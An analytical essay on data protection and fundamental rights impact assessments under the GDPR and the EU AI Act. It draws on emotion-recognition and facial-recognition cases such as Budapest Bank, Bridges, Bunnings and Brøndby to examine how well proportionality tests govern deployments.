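The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators and is separate from the EDPS, published a draft DPIA template in April 2026. Using it is optional for companies. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 June. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced that national regulators would then either adopt the template as their only one or align their own with it. The EDPB had not yet adopted a final version when Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* described the process.

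The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has a place for each stage of the proportionality test. The supplier could fill it in as follows.

| Stage | Field in the template | What the supplier would write |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Purposes of the processing | "Find callers in distress and route them to a trained adviser", with a target and a date |
| Suitability | Data quality, and the effectiveness part of the necessity field | Sensitivity and specificity on its own calls, for each group of callers, and the trial results |
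| Necessity | Necessity, with evidence about the alternatives | How many distressed callers staff and the keypad reach without the software |
| Balancing | Proportionality | The grades for benefit and intrusion, with reasons |
| Safeguards | Measures, each marked "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented" | Separate phone channels, deletion of scores, a rule that the caller's answer overrides the score |
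| Decision | Reject, consult the regulator, approve, or approve with conditions | Approval for a six-month trial, on condition that the keypad question runs first |

The template's footnotes refer companies to the EDPS's necessity toolkit and proportionality guidelines. This gives a company's assessor an official reason to use them.

The template also usefully distinguishes harm caused by a system working as planned from harm caused by leaks, errors and attacks. An assessor who thinks mainly about security could write at length about stolen recordings and overlook the helpline's main intrusion, which is that software working exactly as intended analyses 10,000 voices a day. The EDPB also notes that a company may have to treat a very severe harm as unacceptable even when it is unlikely.

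The last page is weaker. To approve the processing, the company must confirm that the remaining risks are acceptable and that national law does not require it to consult the regulator, but it does not have to confirm that the processing is necessary or proportionate. Giving reasons for the decision is optional. A company could therefore fill in the necessity field badly and still tick "approved". The template also has a field for recalculating risk after the company adds safeguards, but none for repeating the necessity test and the balancing, which the EDPS recommends after every change. The supplier should add both.

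### Two neighbouring assessments

A company that relies on its legitimate interests also needs a legitimate interests assessment. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the company must meet all three conditions of this legal ground: legitimate interest, necessity and balancing. This assessment goes in the legal basis field of the DPIA template.

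The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for some deployers of high-risk systems. *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires one from bodies governed by public law and private companies that provide public services, and from banks and insurers when they use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

| | Legitimate interests assessment | DPIA | FRIA |
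|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any company that relies on legitimate interests | Any organisation whose processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The deployers listed in Article 27 |
| Main content | The interest, necessity and balancing | The processing, necessity and proportionality, risks and safeguards | How, how long and on whom the deployer will use the system, the likely harms, human oversight and complaints |
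| Role of the regulator | Can ask to see it | The company must consult it if high risk remains | Receives the results |
| Main omission | A plan for managing risks | Harm that does not come from data processing | Necessity and less intrusive alternatives |

The omission in the last column is surprising because the FRIA has the broadest name of the three. Article 27 does not require the deployer to ask whether it needs the system at all. A deployer could describe every group at risk, appoint a supervisor and open a complaints line without considering an alternative such as a keypad. In similar cases, Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an assessment that the provider has already made, even though the provider has an interest in selling the product.

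Article 27(4), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, partly fixes this by having the FRIA complement a DPIA that already meets some of the FRIA's requirements. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two by describing the AI system once and covering necessity and proportionality in the DPIA part. An assessor who has to write both documents should do the same.

The FRIA's breadth also makes it hard to do well. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, point out that earlier impact assessments covered one right or a few related ones, whereas a FRIA presumably has to consider every right a system might affect. They call the methods for identifying and assessing risks to these rights relatively immature. Companies had worked with data protection principles for years before the GDPR but have no comparable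 experience with the other rights.

It is unclear whether the energy supplier must do a FRIA. The AI Act's preamble lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services, but not energy. A utility that is a public body must do a FRIA. Article 27 exempts safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, but a customer helpline is not a safety component.

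The Commission published a draft FRIA template on 16 November 2026, with a notice explaining which deployers must complete it. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Once the template is final, those deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act's product rules. The duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

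If the supplier analyses only callers who have consented, it no longer relies on legitimate interests and doesn't need a legitimate interests assessment. The DPIA is then the only required document that contains the necessity test and the balancing, so a thin DPIA would leave no other record of them to check.

### Harm that does not come from data

A DPIA deals with risks from the processing of personal data. For a companion chatbot, it would cover leaked conversations, the use of what users confide for advertising, and the retention of what children have typed, but it would not clearly cover the harm of a chatbot telling every user that it missed them.

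An assessor could use the DPIA to examine some of the ways a chatbot encourages dependence. The GDPR protects people's rights and freedoms in general, not only their privacy, and a chatbot that uses a man's remarks about his divorce to keep him talking is processing his data. This argument fails if the chatbot uses a stock phrase that draws on nothing about him. The FRIA does not cover such cases either, because the AI Act does not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk. For now, a provider could complete every assessment that the GDPR and the AI Act require without examining whether its product makes adults dependent. The proposed KIDS Act would require a risk assessment, but only for services that minors can access.

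The provider can add the missing part voluntarily, by putting each rapport feature through the three stages and attaching the results to the DPIA.

The helpline has a smaller version of this problem. If the analysis deters a customer from calling, she creates no call data, so an assessor who looks only at callers would miss her.

### Budapest Bank

The best-documented failed assessment of emotion recognition is from Hungary. The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the Hungarian regulator's summary of the case.

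Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to choose which customers to ring back to ask what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

The bank had not told customers about any of this, and customers had no technical means of objecting. Its privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its staff's work and improve their efficiency.

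The regulator learned of the software by chance, during another procedure, and opened an investigation in 2021. It found that the bank had done both a balancing test and a DPIA. The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and running its operations efficiently, but its balancing test did not separate the processing for these two purposes. Its DPIA correctly concluded that the analysis was high-risk but offered no real way of reducing the risk. The safeguards it named, information for customers and a right to object, were not provided in practice. According to CMS, the regulator also found that the bank had not actually examined proportionality and had trivialised the risks.

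On 8 February 2022 the regulator ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states and to continue the analysis only in a way that complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 (CMS gives €675,675). Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision, but they do not give the court's reasoning. The ruling therefore makes the outcome more secure but gives other companies little additional guidance.

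The list of infringements covers lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design, but not Article 35. The bank had written a DPIA and rated the risk honestly, so the DPIA itself was not an infringement. But it did not help the bank, because it showed that the bank had recognised a high risk and gone ahead. A bank that has found a high risk and has no working safeguards should consult the regulator under Article 36. This bank evidently had not done so, since the regulator discovered the software through an unrelated procedure.

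### What the bank should have written

An adequate assessment would have started with a separate entry for each aim: finding unhappy customers, checking call quality and rating employees.

The bank could easily have collected evidence on suitability. Employees were already ringing customers from the top of the list and asking about their complaints. If they had also rung a random sample, the bank would have learned whether the software found unhappy customers more often than random selection did. The regulator warned that the results of such software are hard to verify and may be biased, so the bank should also have compared the error rates for different groups of customers.

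On necessity, the obvious alternative was to ask callers at the end of the call whether they wanted to be phoned back. For quality checks, a manager could have listened to a sample of recordings. The bank might have found that neither worked well enough, but it would have had to try both and record the figures. It should also have justified the 45-day retention period. A list that employees use to make follow-up calls does not obviously need to be kept that long, even if the recording does.

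The bank could have put into practice the two safeguards that existed only on paper. Because the software ran at night, the bank had several hours after each call to exclude customers who objected. It could have announced the analysis at the start of the call and let callers press a key to opt out, and the system could then have skipped their recordings. As CMS explains, the right to object is useless once the company has finished the processing.

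Even with these changes, the bank would probably have failed the balancing stage, since it was reading the emotions of every caller largely for its own commercial benefit. The regulator did not rule that AI analysis of customer calls is unlawful in itself, but CMS reads the decision as hinting that only freely given, informed consent could justify this kind of processing. An honest assessment might therefore have led the bank to an opt-in scheme or a keyword search with no emotion analysis. Under rules that took effect in February 2025, the AI Act would also prohibit the bank from inferring its employees' emotions from the same recordings.

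### How good are real assessments?

The most substantial recent evidence comes from Ireland, where many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) reported in September that it had dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and had read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. It recommended changes in most cases.

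According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, transparency was the most common subject, coming up in 72% of decisions by the DPC's supervision staff. Some companies thought they had good reasons for saying little, for instance that fraudsters might evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. The regulator replied that no later explanation makes up for failing to inform people before the processing starts. It also told companies not to rely on hard-to-find notices.

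These figures suggest that even large companies with specialist lawyers often leave gaps. They do not show what share of assessments is adequate, because the regulator counted products and problems and did not grade DPIAs. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, so companies that avoid regulators may well do worse. Some of the changes were small. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* says that after the regulator raised concerns about the chatbot of Etsy, an online marketplace, the company added a link to its Help Centre and a reference to retention periods in its privacy policy.

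On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission disclosed that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their AI agents or similar tools could read. Those messages include the words of people who wrote to a user without knowing that an agent was involved. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), the regulator called such training a serious intrusion that breaches the GDPR, and it said the companies had now promised not to do it. Any impact assessments the companies had written did not stop the plans before the regulator objected.

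Few companies will get that attention. Arthur Cox reports that the Irish regulator had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for 25% of the regulator's dealings with companies. The regulator probably wouldn't see a regional energy supplier's DPIA until a customer complained.

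Regulators chose the Hungarian, Spanish and Irish cases, so they don't show how common poor assessments are. A random sample would be better evidence, but the GDPR does not require companies to publish their DPIAs.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer, such as a DPO or an outside auditor, should first find out whether the assessment could have changed the decision. The following signs suggest that someone wrote it afterwards:

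- **Dates:** the company signed the contract with the vendor before it completed the DPIA, or the version history has a single entry from the week of the launch.
- **Aim:** the stated purpose names the technology, as in "detect emotion in callers' voices".
- **Evidence:** every accuracy figure comes from the vendor, and none comes from the company's own callers.
- **Alternatives:** the only alternative is to do nothing, or the author dismisses each one in a sentence without a trial or a cost estimate.
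- **Risk ratings:** high risks become low after the company adds a training course or a policy, and the author does not explain how either would prevent the harm.
- **Safeguards:** the system is running, but its main safeguards are still marked "planned". The reviewer should try them, for example by ringing the helpline and objecting.
- **Advice:** the DPO's comments are missing, or they are dated after the approval, or the company rejected them without giving a reason.
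- **Outcome:** the company dropped no feature and shortened no storage period as a result of the assessment.

One of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation. For example, a company that bought its software years ago could have a late DPIA because the law or the risk has since changed. Several signs together justify redoing the test, starting with the aim.

The reviewer should then check what has happened since. Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes, and the EDPB's template recognises changes in the processing and in its organisational or social context. A deployer with a FRIA must update it when any of its required elements changes. For the helpline, these events should reopen the assessment:

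| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Suitability, by repeating the accuracy test on the supplier's own calls, and the legal classification if the software now infers something new |
| Someone proposes a new purpose, such as training AI on the recordings or passing scores to the sales team | Everything from the aim onwards, and the notice to callers |
| The supplier extends the alert from the arrears line to all callers | Suitability and balancing, since the share of correct flags could fall from about 70% to 22% |
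| The keypad question or staff training improves | Necessity |
| The supplier keeps scores for longer | Necessity and balancing |
| Complaints show that the software misses callers with a particular accent | Suitability for that group, and balancing |

A change in circumstances can also strengthen the case for the alert. If energy prices rose so sharply that 15% of callers were in distress instead of 5%, about 48% of the same software's flags would be right. The supplier would then have better grounds for using the alert than when it wrote the DPIA, but would need to check whether more callers were also pressing the key.

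An assessment of simulated rapport also needs a fixed review date, because users can become dependent without any update, complaint or new purpose to prompt a review. The provider of a companion chatbot could check every three months whether long-term users are chatting for longer, later at night or after saying they want to stop, and reopen the assessment if they are.

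## How well the test would govern deployments

A reviewer can catch a careless assessment, but the proportionality test can decide which deployments go ahead only if careful assessors also reach similar answers on similar facts. Rulings on emotion recognition are still scarce, so the best evidence comes from rulings on facial recognition, in which software compares people's faces with a watchlist or a police database. Facial recognition identifies people and doesn't read their feelings, but live scanning in public places raises the same difficulty as the helpline because the system has to scan everybody to find a few people.

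### What courts and regulators have decided about faces

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions. The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, which the software compared with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff. He was not on a watchlist, and the software automatically deleted faces it did not match. He sued, and lost in 2019.

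Bridges won much of his appeal in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the facial recognition scanning was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. But the court ruled against the police for other reasons. No clear guidance governed where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, so the interference with the right to private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the assumption that the scanning did not infringe that right. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

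The judges weighed only the effect on Bridges. According to Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, they refused to let small effects on many other people add up to a large one: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." The EDPS's guidelines support the opposite approach. An assessor who followed the English judges would weigh the effect of voice analysis on one caller and disregard the other 9,999.

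In April 2026, the High Court decided a second English challenge, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system had matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo argued that the force's policy left officers too much discretion, but they did not challenge its proportionality. The judges upheld the policy, partly because officers must assess proportionality before every deployment. They treated the test as a safeguard even though the police apply it to themselves. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

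The Austrian police lost a facial recognition case in 2026 without any weighing of interests. They had photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared the picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. He learned of this only when he asked for his data. The campaign group epicenter.works, which filed his complaint, reports in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that the police had relied on a general provision lawmakers wrote for fingerprint records. The authority held that this was not a sufficient legal basis for the technology, which the police had used since 2020.

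*Your face is not new to me* (Mobilio, 2023) reports that the Italian regulator similarly objected in 2021 that no law governed a live facial recognition system developed for the Interior Ministry. The authorities in Wales, Austria and Italy thus all objected that the rules were missing or too loose. The requirement for adequate rules comes before suitability, necessity and balancing, and it is the most predictable part of the analysis because a police lawyer can look up whether a statute covers facial recognition.

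### Where assessors disagreed

The clearest disagreement about the stages comes from Australia. Australian law is not EU law, but the privacy regulator and the tribunal that reviewed its decision both examined suitability, alternatives and proportionality. Between November 2018 and November 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings scanned the face of everyone who entered any of 63 stores, to find people it had recorded as violent or as thieves. The table is based on DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs*.

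| Stage | Privacy Commissioner, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | The system worked only against repeat offenders already in the database | It was effective alongside other security measures, and store managers described a "dramatic" effect |
| Alternatives | Bunnings already had guards, trained staff, ordinary cameras and notices banning offenders | Nothing else could find known offenders as consistently in large stores with several entrances |
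| Balancing | Bunnings collected sensitive data from hundreds of thousands of people to act against relatively few | The system held each face for about four milliseconds and then deleted it |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The Commissioner and the tribunal disagreed partly on the law. Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* explains that the Commissioner asked whether the collection was necessary, while the tribunal asked only whether Bunnings reasonably believed it was. They also weighed the same facts differently, with the Commissioner giving most weight to the number of people scanned and the tribunal to how briefly the system held their faces. When considering alternatives, the tribunal in effect used the strict reading of necessity.

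They did agree that Bunnings had told customers too little and had not put proper procedures in place. A sign saying that video surveillance "may include facial recognition" was not enough. As in the European police cases, assessors agreed about notice and procedure but disagreed about the weighing.

The Commissioner did not appeal. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* calls the ruling a "useful case study, rather than a green light". Another retailer would have trouble predicting its own result from it. The same Commissioner had found against Kmart, which scanned everyone entering 28 stores to catch refund fraud. According to Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition*, she thought the collection disproportionate and found that less intrusive methods existed. Refund fraud is less serious than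 violence, so the two outcomes may be compatible, but a shop that suffers both would have to guess which one its own case would follow.

European regulators have also reached different decisions on facial recognition at sports clubs. In Datatilsynet's *Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse* (2019), the Danish data protection authority allowed the football club Brøndby IF to scan fans' faces at its gates to find people it had banned. The club had to delete scans that produced no match, put up signs and ban people only on objective and proportionate grounds. In February 2021 the French authority warned a sports club that a very similar plan was unlawful, according to *CNIL warns a French Sports Club against Using Facial Recognition*. The GDPR applied in both countries, but Danish law lets the regulator authorise such processing in the public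 interest, while the French authority found no national provision that allowed it.

### A formula for facial recognition

Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, tried to make these judgements more systematic by plotting them on a graph. The vertical axis is the loss of privacy, which rises with the number of people scanned and depends on the kind of place. The horizontal axis is the harm that the wanted person might do. Each type of case fills a rectangle on the graph, and a line separates deployment from non-deployment. Its height at harm *h* is:

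s(h) = w × hʳ − t

- **w** is the probability that the wanted person will appear.
- **r** is the reliability of the software, from 0 to 1.
- **t** is a penalty for duration: 0 for less than a week, 0.25 for a couple of weeks and 0.5 for more than a month.

If more than half of the rectangle lies below the line, the deployment is proportionate.

With perfect software and a short deployment, the line is straight and the rule becomes a threshold. Scanning an airport or stadium for a terrorist is justified only if the probability that the terrorist appears is greater than the rectangle's height divided by its width. Negri and colleagues vary that ratio to represent how much a society values privacy, using 3/13 (23%), 3/9 (33%) and 3/5 (60%). If the police think there is a 50% chance that the terrorist will appear, scanning is proportionate in the first two societies and disproportionate in the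 third.

They applied the graph to three real cases:

- **Police trials in London.** In Stratford in 2018, about 10,000 scanned faces produced five alerts and no arrests. In Romford in 2019, about 10,100 produced 13 matches and three arrests. The graph supports such trials only if the people on the watchlist threatened lives, and the information available did not settle that.
- **The search for an escaped terrorism suspect in 2023.** Scanning was proportionate even in busy stations.
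- **Brøndby's stadium.** Negri and colleagues do not recommend it, because the banned fans' offences fall below the lowest level of harm on their scale. The Danish regulator had authorised this very system.

Negri and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. They set the probability of an appearance at 0.3 for both the London trials and Brøndby, but called it "moderate" in one case and "relatively high" in the other. They acknowledge that they have not tried the graph with authorities. They did not measure whether deployments that pass the test do more good than those that fail. They mention patrols and ordinary cameras as milder options, but the formula has no term for how well those would work, so it omits the necessity stage. Like Alexy's weight formula, their formula makes it easier to see where people disagree but does not settle the disagreement.

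### Who should decide

The people who know most about a deployment are usually the ones who gain from it.

| Decision-maker | Information | Independence | Speed, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The most, including its own trial data | The least | Days or weeks, before launch |
| Regulator | Can demand documents, but sees few products closely | High | Brøndby's request to scan at away matches took six months; the Austrian decision came more than three years after the photograph |
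| Court or tribunal | What the two sides put before it | Very high | *Bridges* ended two years and eight months after the first scan he complained of; Bunnings won more than seven years after its first scan |
| Legislature | Advice on a whole technology, little on any one product | Answers to voters, but companies lobby it | The AI Act's workplace ban took effect almost four years after the original proposal |

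An energy supplier's own assessor can be a weak judge even if honest. The supplier sees the gain in its accounts as fewer unpaid bills, but the loss to callers isn't recorded anywhere. If a customer stops ringing because she dislikes the analysis, the supplier saves the cost of the call. The supplier also defines the aim, chooses the evidence and grades the intrusion, and a single grade can decide the result. People who could correct a mistake seldom know about it, as with the protester in Vienna before he asked for his data.

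Competition makes this worse. Suppose ten suppliers consider the same disproportionate product, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one of them launches it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The others then feel pressure to follow the least careful company. Something similar has happened with facial recognition. Mobilio reports that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon suspended the development or sale of the technology for American police departments until there was national regulation. Clearview AI, a start-up that built its database from pictures on the internet, sold its system to more than 600 agencies.

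Outside review would help most if it came before launch. The AI Act already has a model for this in its rules on live facial recognition by the police. Negri and colleagues explain that the Act bans the practice except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects of listed serious crimes. Even then, the police must complete an impact assessment, limit the time, place and people covered, and in principle get prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Under a similar rule for emotion recognition, the supplier would still run the trial, but someone else would assess the result.

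The effect of such a review would depend on what the reviewer asked. If it asked only whether the supplier's belief was reasonable, as the Australian tribunal did, most of the supplier's judgements would stand. A regulator may also hear only one side of the case. When Brøndby applied to extend its system, it reported a good experience with it. In Datatilsynet's *Brøndby IF har fået lov til udvidet brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* (2023), the Danish authority agreed that its original reasons still applied, and its published reasoning does not compare the system with any alternative. If a debt advice charity had the supplier's trial data and a right to reply, the review would be much harder to pass.

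Courts are better at hearing both sides, but they decide only the claims brought to them. The judges in the Metropolitan Police case stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. They also refused to consider expert reports on how far the scanning reached and how well it worked, because neither was relevant to the legal question, though both are central for an assessor.

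Legislatures can settle a question for everybody, but they do not always choose restraint. The Danish government has proposed making facial recognition compulsory at some football grounds, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark mandates facial recognition to keep violent fans out of football stadiums*.

### One design and millions of uses

South Wales Police scanned about 10,000 faces per deployment on average. At one assessment per 10,000 people, an assistant with ten million users a day would need 1,000 assessments daily, which nobody could do. A provider has to assess the assistant's design instead, meaning its default warmth, its memory, how it ends conversations and any emotion it infers from a voice.

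However, the same default affects users differently. A warm reply that suits a customer with a billing question may make a user who talks to nobody else more attached to the assistant. The provider can't ask which of these people is typing, but it can use its own records, subject to data protection law, to estimate how common each kind of use is. It could then test the design on the groups most likely to be harmed, and leave the businesses that build on the assistant to assess their own settings. The energy supplier, unlike the model's maker, knows that many of its callers are in arrears.

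The reasoning in *Bridges* would obscure the importance of how many people a deployment affects. At the rate of extra dependency in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ten million users of a warm assistant would include more than 400,000 additional people with signs of dependency, even though the assistant looks harmless when judged by its effect on one average user. A provider should therefore assess the number of people seriously affected as well as the average effect.

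Scale also has advantages. A ruling on one police force's policy covers one city or region, whereas a regulator could protect all of a popular assistant's users with one examination. The provider can afford a proper randomised trial and can correct a fault for everyone in a single update.

Model updates are harder to govern. Datatilsynet required Brøndby to report any change in the circumstances described in its application, which is workable for a stadium. But a provider that changes its model every few weeks would send the regulator too many notices to handle. A more practical approach would be to run the same test conversations on every version, measure warmth and resistance to goodbyes, and redo the assessment whenever a score leaves an agreed range. That range would have to be based on evidence, because attachment in the trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a small change towards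 the middle could matter more than a large one at the extreme.

Comparing each version only with the last would still miss a slow drift like the one in the Danish football case, where each step was small beside the one before. In 2019 one club got permission to scan faces at its own gates. In 2023 it could also scan at away matches and add offenders from stadium camera pictures. By September 2025 the authority had allowed the system for all 12 clubs in the top division, according to Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse*. The league announced in Divisionsforeningen's *Ansigtsgenkendelse implementeres på alle stadioner i 3F Superliga* (2026) that 11 of the 12 stadiums would use it from the spring. The authority did not allow it in the second division, where it did not consider the scanning necessary for an important public interest.

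### Bans or case-by-case decisions

Mobilio notes that in 2021 the EDPB and the EDPS jointly called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features in publicly accessible places. They also wanted to prohibit inferring emotions, with exceptions such as health uses. Several advocacy groups, including EDRi, the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and the American privacy group EPIC, have also campaigned for bans on emotion recognition.

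The Danish drift and the weakness of self-assessment are good arguments for a ban. A ban is also easier to understand and takes less work to apply, since nobody has to grade anything. It doesn't depend on a customer in arrears finding out about the software, complaining and waiting three years for a decision. It treats competitors alike, so a careful company does not lose business to a careless one.

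A complete ban would also block uses that might help people. A hospital might want software that notices distress in a patient who cannot speak. A lone worker's alarm might respond to fear, and an autistic person might choose an app that suggests what a colleague's expression could mean. The evidence on accuracy gives reason to doubt that these uses would work, but a ban would stop anyone from finding out. Mobilio therefore wants regulators to weigh risks case by case and reject a use outright only when no conditions could make it acceptable.

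The choice depends partly on how often assessors make mistakes. Suppose companies propose 100 deployments of some kind, and a perfectly informed judge would approve some of them. Count one error for each good deployment that the rule blocks and one for each bad deployment that it allows. Assume, using invented rates, that an independent assessor approves 30% of the bad deployments and blocks 20% of the good ones. A company assessing itself also blocks 20% of the good ones but approves 60% of the bad ones.

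| Good deployments out of 100 | Ban all | Independent assessor | Company assesses itself | Allow all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 56 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 21 | 24 | 10 |

On these assumptions, a ban works best when fewer than about 27 of the 100 deployments are good, general permission works best when more than about 78 are, and independent testing works best in between. Less accurate testing makes a fixed rule the better choice more often. If companies assess themselves, testing works best only between about 43 and 67.

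Wrong approvals and wrong refusals may not do equal harm either. If a wrong approval did three times as much damage as a wrong refusal, a ban would do less total damage than independent testing until about 53 of the 100 deployments were good. That ratio might fit uses whose harm is hard to undo, such as a child's dependence on a chatbot. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the assessments, and including it would favour fixed rules a little more.

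Legislatures can combine the approaches, and the AI Act already does so in part. Its workplace ban in effect puts most emotion recognition of employees in the first row of the table. Software that finds the moment when a debtor sounds most frightened and chatbots that use guilt to stop a user leaving seem to belong there too. The distress alert belongs in the middle, where an honest trial could come out for or against it. A warm tone in a short customer service chat probably belongs in the last row, and requiring a full assessment for it would use up effort better spent on harder cases.

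Mixed rules still leave room for dispute over borderline cases, as the AI Act shows. Evidence can also move a use from one row to another. A ban would therefore need a review date, like any other measure, and an exception for supervised research to give lawmakers new evidence to review.

Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that the face search engine PimEyes is still operating, although the EU has prohibited certain kinds of facial database for more than a year. The responsible German regulator has said little about it. An unenforced ban stops honest companies from offering good uses while bad ones continue. Case-by-case testing would have the same problem, because a regulator that can't act against one well-known search engine is unlikely to check thousands of assessments.
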